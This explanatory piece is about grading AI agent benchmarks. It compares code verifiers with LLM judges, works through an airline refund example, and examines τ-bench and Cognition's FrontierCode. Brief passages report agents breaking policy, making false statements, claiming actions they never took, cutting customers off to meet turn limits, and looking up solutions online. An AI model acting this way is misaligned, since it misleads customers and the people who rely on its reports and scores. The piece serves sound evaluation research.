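An evaluator should prefer code wherever it can check the criterion, because code takes few resources to run and gives the same result every time. If the criterion is fully specified, that result is also correct.

The first premise is mostly true, but it leaves out the work of writing the code and maintaining it. OSWorld's checks, for example, broke when websites changed. If the airline wants to grade fifty old conversations once, prompting a judge may take less work. Code is worth writing when the airline runs the same checks on every new version of its agent. Its consistency also helps there, because variation in the grader can't cause a change in the score.

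Good evidence supports the second premise when the thing to check is exact. *OpenComputer* (2026), which tests agents that operate computer software, compared two graders with human verdicts on 120 tasks. The hard-coded verifier matched the human verdict on 113 tasks and an LLM judge did so on 95. Part of the difference arose because the verifier read the application's exact state, while the judge worked from a log of the agent's actions and a selection of screenshots, where a near miss can look like a finished task. A judge that could query the same state might do better.

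A program and a language model can also grade different parts of a single action. In Gaia2, a benchmark from Meta, agents use simulated phone apps such as email and a calendar. When an agent replies to an email, code can check by ID that it chose the right email, and a language model judges whether the reply says what it should. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) tested this combination on 450 runs that people had labeled. It agreed with the labels 98% of the time, compared with 72% for a language model alone. Of the runs that the combination passed, 99% deserved to pass, compared with 53% for the language model alone.

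But fully specifying a task is hard. *ARE* (2025), which describes the platform behind Gaia2, acknowledges that its verifier relies on the assumption that no other action would serve the user equally well. Tasks therefore have to state the user's preferences clearly, which real customers often don't do. Tests also enforce any mistakes in their specification. The pylint tests in SWE-bench Verified, for example, required a specific name for a helper function that the task had never mentioned.

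An evaluator who wants to use code where possible may check something close to the criterion instead of the criterion itself, because a program can nearly always do that. In Anthropic's example of a refund task, one criterion is that the agent clearly explained the resolution. A program can confirm that the message contains an amount and a date, but a message with both can still confuse the customer. The same example limits the conversation to ten turns. That makes sense if the airline wants short conversations, but it would be a poor measure of helpfulness, because an agent can stay within the limit by cutting the customer off.

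Checking the database in τ-bench is a substitute for checking the whole run, and it can miss many violations. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran three models on the benchmark's airline and retail tasks and had GPT-5 review the transcripts for broken rules, false statements and ignored requests. GPT-5 found at least one such violation in 27% to 78% of the runs that τ-bench counted as successes, depending on the model and domain. The researchers read all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 had flagged and confirmed about 94% of them. They didn't read the runs it had cleared, so the true figures could be higher. GPT-5 was also one of the three models tested, and its reviews of its own runs may have been lenient.

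Model graders can also drift from the criterion, for example by rewarding length instead of quality. Comparing a grader's verdicts with people's verdicts on the original criterion shows whether it has drifted. Scripts need this check as much as model graders do, though a few dozen well-chosen outputs may be enough to expose a bad script.

The evaluator should write down the criterion before choosing a grader, then use a program if its verdicts would match those of a well-informed person on both good and bad outputs. If a program can do this for only part of the criterion, it should grade that part, and a model or a person should grade the rest.

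### Grading one refund

Suppose a customer paid $80 for a flight that the airline then cancelled. The policy refunds the fare, up to $100, within five business days. The airline has five criteria for how its agent handles the request:

| Criterion | Grader | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The refund record is valid | Schema check | The airline has fixed the fields and their formats |
| The amount is within policy | Arithmetic on the fare and the refund | The policy gives a formula, and both numbers are in the database |
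| The refund is in the database | State check | The agent's message can't settle this |
| The policy text supports the agent's claims | LLM judge with the policy, the conversation and the tool results | Wording varies, but each claim is close to a factual question |
| The tone is polite | LLM judge with a rubric, tested against people | The standard is human judgment |

The schema check confirms, for instance, that the record has a booking number and an amount in dollars. It would also pass a record with another customer's booking number, so the state check has to look for the refund on this booking.

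Anthropic's example checks the amount by requiring the refund call to have a value of at most 100. That matches "the refund is at most $100", but the airline's policy requires more. The check would pass a $20 refund to a customer who is owed $80, and it might pass two separate refunds of $100. A better check adds up all refunds on the booking and compares the total with the fare or $100, whichever is lower. If the policy allows exceptions for hardship, the program can still settle ordinary cases and send the others to a person.

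The judge that checks the agent's claims needs to see the agent's tool calls as well as the policy. In some runs that τ-bench counted as successes, GPT-5 told the customer it would do something and then never made the tool call, which a judge can't catch without seeing the calls. An agent can also do the right thing and describe the rule wrongly, so Cao and colleagues grade what the agent did separately from what it told the customer about the policy. Their judge made some mistakes, such as treating "forfeited" and "non-refundable" as different claims.

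Anthropic recommends a separate judge for each dimension, so that a warm apology can't raise the verdict on accuracy. It also suggests letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information. The airline can send those cases to a person instead of counting them as passes or failures.

Tone scores may not help much in comparing agents. All three models in Cao and colleagues' study scored a perfect 1.00 on tone in both domains, though the criterion only required language to be professional and not dismissive. An airline that gets the same result can keep the criterion as a safeguard, but can't use it to choose between the models.

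Adding criteria for every step can make grading too strict. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes an airline run that got full marks on τ²-bench, while a tool that checks procedures flagged the agent for not looking up the booking again after cancelling it. The tool took that requirement from a plan it had predicted. Checking again is good practice because a tool call can fail without an error message, but failing the agent for not doing so would be harsh if the airline's policy doesn't require it and the cancellation went through.

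### Turning five verdicts into one score

Anthropic lists three ways to combine graders. The evaluator can require every grader to pass, require a weighted score to reach a threshold, or mix the two. Suppose the airline sets a threshold of 75% and gives 3 points each for the amount and the database, 2 for the claims, and 1 each for the record and the tone.

In one run, the agent refunds $80 correctly and politely but promises the money within 24 hours. It fails only the criterion on claims. Its weighted score of 8 out of 10 is enough to pass, but it would fail if every criterion had to be met.

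Two other runs show the opposite weakness. In the hybrid column, the first four criteria are mandatory, and a run that meets them gets its weighted score.

| Run | Weighted score | All must pass | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right refund, false promise about timing | 80% | Fail | 0% |
| Right refund, curt message | 90% | Fail | 90% |
| Refund of $120, everything else right | 70% | Fail | 0% |

Under weighted scoring, good manners and a tidy record can offset a false promise. Requiring every criterion fails a response for a curt message just as it does for an overpayment. The hybrid fits this airline best only because the airline considers a false promise unacceptable and a curt message tolerable. Another company might make tone mandatory, for example on a support line for bereaved families.

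One wrong rejection on a mandatory criterion fails a good run, so before giving a grader a veto, the airline should consider how reliable the grader is as well as how much the criterion matters. If a criterion is too important to make optional but its judge is unreliable, a person can review the rejections.

*Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) counts a customer-service task as passed only if every check passes. The final database must match a goal state, and on the seven tasks with requirements for what the agent says, the agent must meet those too.

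Cao and colleagues apply a stricter version by multiplying pass-or-fail verdicts:

$$U' = U \cdot I_{pc} \cdot I_{pf} \cdot I_{ec} \cdot I_{df} \cdot I_{intent} \cdot I_{qf}$$

$U$ is 1 if the run passes τ-bench's own check and 0 if it doesn't. The other factors are 1 if the agent followed the policy, described it accurately, did what it claimed to have done, reported data correctly, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question. A single 0 makes the product 0. The table shows their results on the retail tasks, with the plain average of the seven pass rates added for comparison:

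| Model | τ-bench success | Average of seven pass rates | All seven must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 92% | 58% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 74% | 16% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 84% | 27% |

Mistral beats Kimi by τ-bench's count. The researchers point out that the order reverses under their strict rule, but it also reverses under the plain average, so the reversal comes from adding the missing criteria, not from multiplying them. The absolute figures depend heavily on how the criteria are combined, since the same verdicts give Mistral a score of either 74% or 16%.

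Multiplying zeros and ones gives a score that shows little about what needs fixing. Anthropic recommends partial credit, because an agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately. If the airline stores every verdict, it can use the weighted score to track progress and the mandatory criteria to decide on a release. Cao and colleagues note that their rule treats all violations as equally serious, and suggest weighting them by risk.

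Keeping the verdicts separate also shows when two graders disagree. On some τ-bench tasks, a check of the conversation correctly accepted an alternative solution, but the database comparison rejected it because the agent had changed the database. Someone should read such a run before a formula combines the verdicts and counts it as a failure.

### FrontierCode's six methods

FrontierCode, a coding benchmark that Cognition released in June 2026, is the most elaborate public example of dividing a task this way. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the criterion of whether a project's maintainer would merge the code, which METR's study had found tests alone don't settle. More than 20 maintainers wrote the 150 tasks, drawn from 36 open-source repositories, and spent over 40 hours on each task.

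| Method | What happens | The patch passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | Code runs the benchmark's tests on the patch | All the tests pass |
| Command | Code runs a shell command, such as the project's build or style check | The command succeeds |
| Reverse-classical | Code runs the agent's own tests on the unfixed codebase | Those tests fail |
| Scope | Code checks which files changed and by how much, and a model can check where within a file | The changes stay within the limits |
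| Adaptive classical | A model adapts the tests or the application code so that they fit together, and code then runs the tests | The adapted tests pass |
| Prompt | A model reviews the patch against written instructions | Its score reaches a threshold |

FrontierCode's reverse-classical check makes a vague criterion, whether the agent wrote useful tests, into one a program can check. It requires the agent's tests to fail on the unfixed code, as SWE-bench requires of its own tests for a fix.

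The check is still easy to satisfy on some tasks. If the task is to add a new function, any test that calls the function will fail on the old code, whatever else it does. A test that always fails would also satisfy the check. An evaluator should also require the agent's tests to pass on a correct fix, and ideally to fail on a few incorrect fixes.

Scope checks are meant to catch patches that fix the bug but also rewrite large amounts of unrelated code. A list of permitted files is easy to enforce. A limit on changed lines is a less direct measure of whether a patch stays in scope, and a careful but longer fix could exceed it.

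The adaptive method addresses the problem in the pylint case. If an agent's solution gives a helper function a different name from the one the tests expect, a tool called mutagent uses a language model to edit the tests or the application code until the names match. The tests then run as usual. The model makes only a small judgment, and anyone can read what it changed. But the final verdict is no more deterministic than the edit, and a wrong patch could pass if the model also changes an expected value or fixes a bug in the agent's code. Running the whole procedure on patches with known faults would show how often that happens.

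Lu and colleagues apply a version of the rule discussed above. They start with the maintainers' standards and choose a grading method for each one, preferring ordinary tests for whatever code can check deterministically and a model for qualities such as readability.

### Blockers and the `LOG_WARNING` example

Every criterion in FrontierCode is either a *blocker* or a *non-blocker*. Blockers cover faults that would make a maintainer refuse the patch, including incorrect behavior, poor performance and excessive changes. Non-blockers cover matters such as style and readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted total of the criteria it meets.

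A model's average score is therefore its pass rate multiplied by the average score of its passing patches. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at launch, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. A model could get that score by passing 40% of the time with patches that average about 86%, or 69% of the time with patches that average 50%. Cognition also publishes pass rates, but Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, which tracks results from a revised version, charts only the score. The revised version also gives zero to runs flagged for unfair use of the internet, such as looking up a page that contains the solution.

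One task shows how much a single blocker can matter. It asks for a C++ function, `LOG_WARNING`, that prints warnings to the standard error stream with a prefix, and it tells the agent to use the function for every warning in the codebase. Some warnings run over several lines. The maintainer wants the whole warning to go through the function:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n";
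```

Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text today, so testing the program's output can't distinguish them. They would differ if somebody later changed `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, because the second line would still go to the screen. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scores zero.

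The zero is a reasonable verdict on whether to merge the patch as it stands, but it is much less informative about how good the patch is. A reviewer could ask for the change in one sentence, and a patch that doesn't compile gets the same score. Some competent C++ programmers might also not read the instructions as covering the later lines of a warning.

Cognition has each task's author test the criteria on a deliberately lazy or wrong solution and on a valid one that differs from the official solution. The author must also write four solutions that should score at different points between 0 and 100%, which shows whether the weights separate better patches from worse ones.

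### How far to trust Cognition's figures

Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has an interest in how coding agents rank. The announcement is also inconsistent about its main claim about grading quality. In one place it reports that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-bench Pro, and in another that it has 81% fewer misclassification errors than other leading benchmarks. The announcement defines misclassifications to include both correct patches that fail and wrong patches that pass.

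The difference could be large. Suppose an older benchmark wrongly passes 20 patches and wrongly fails 20. If a new one cuts the wrong passes by 81% but doesn't reduce the wrong failures, it makes about 24 errors instead of 40, only 40% fewer. Cognition sensibly keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, but this prevents outsiders from recounting the errors.

The company also ranks its own models on the benchmark. In Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), its new coding model scored 50.0% on the 100 hardest tasks of version 1.1, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A month later the company published a harder version, on which SWE-2 did much worse. These are five of the eight models in its comparison:

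| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Cognition's own product, SWE-2, fell from third to sixth of the eight. This is some evidence that Cognition didn't bias the new version in SWE-2's favor, but it can't replace an outside audit.

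Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) draws on 55% more repositories than version 1.1 and has 43% more blocking criteria, and its reference solutions change 67% more files. Its lower scores therefore reflect several changes at once. The extra blocking criteria alone would lower scores and widen the gaps between models. Suppose one model meets each criterion 98% of the time and another 93%, independently. With ten criteria per task, they pass 82% and 48% of tasks. With fourteen, they pass 75% and 36%.

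The code a project merged is also not a safe reference solution. Reviews often found subtle faults in it, so the reference solutions differ from the merged change in 80% of the tasks, up from 60% in the first version. In one case, an automated audit found a security vulnerability, which Cognition reported to the maintainers.

Version 2.0 puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the prompt leaves out but an agent should infer. For example, if the prompt reports a bug in one part of the code and a parallel part has the same bug, the agent must fix both. This conflicts with Anthropic's advice that everything a grader checks should be clear from the task description. OpenAI's audits also counted tests for undescribed features as flaws.

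The two positions are compatible if the agent can find the missing requirement in the codebase. A developer who looks around will notice the second copy of a bug, but can't find out that the tests expect a helper called `get_annotation`. Cognition's researchers solved a random subset of the original tasks themselves to check that the instructions were clear and the grading fair. For a thoroughness criterion, it is best to have developers who haven't seen the rubric solve the task. If most of them fix only the bug described in the prompt, the criterion shouldn't be a blocker.
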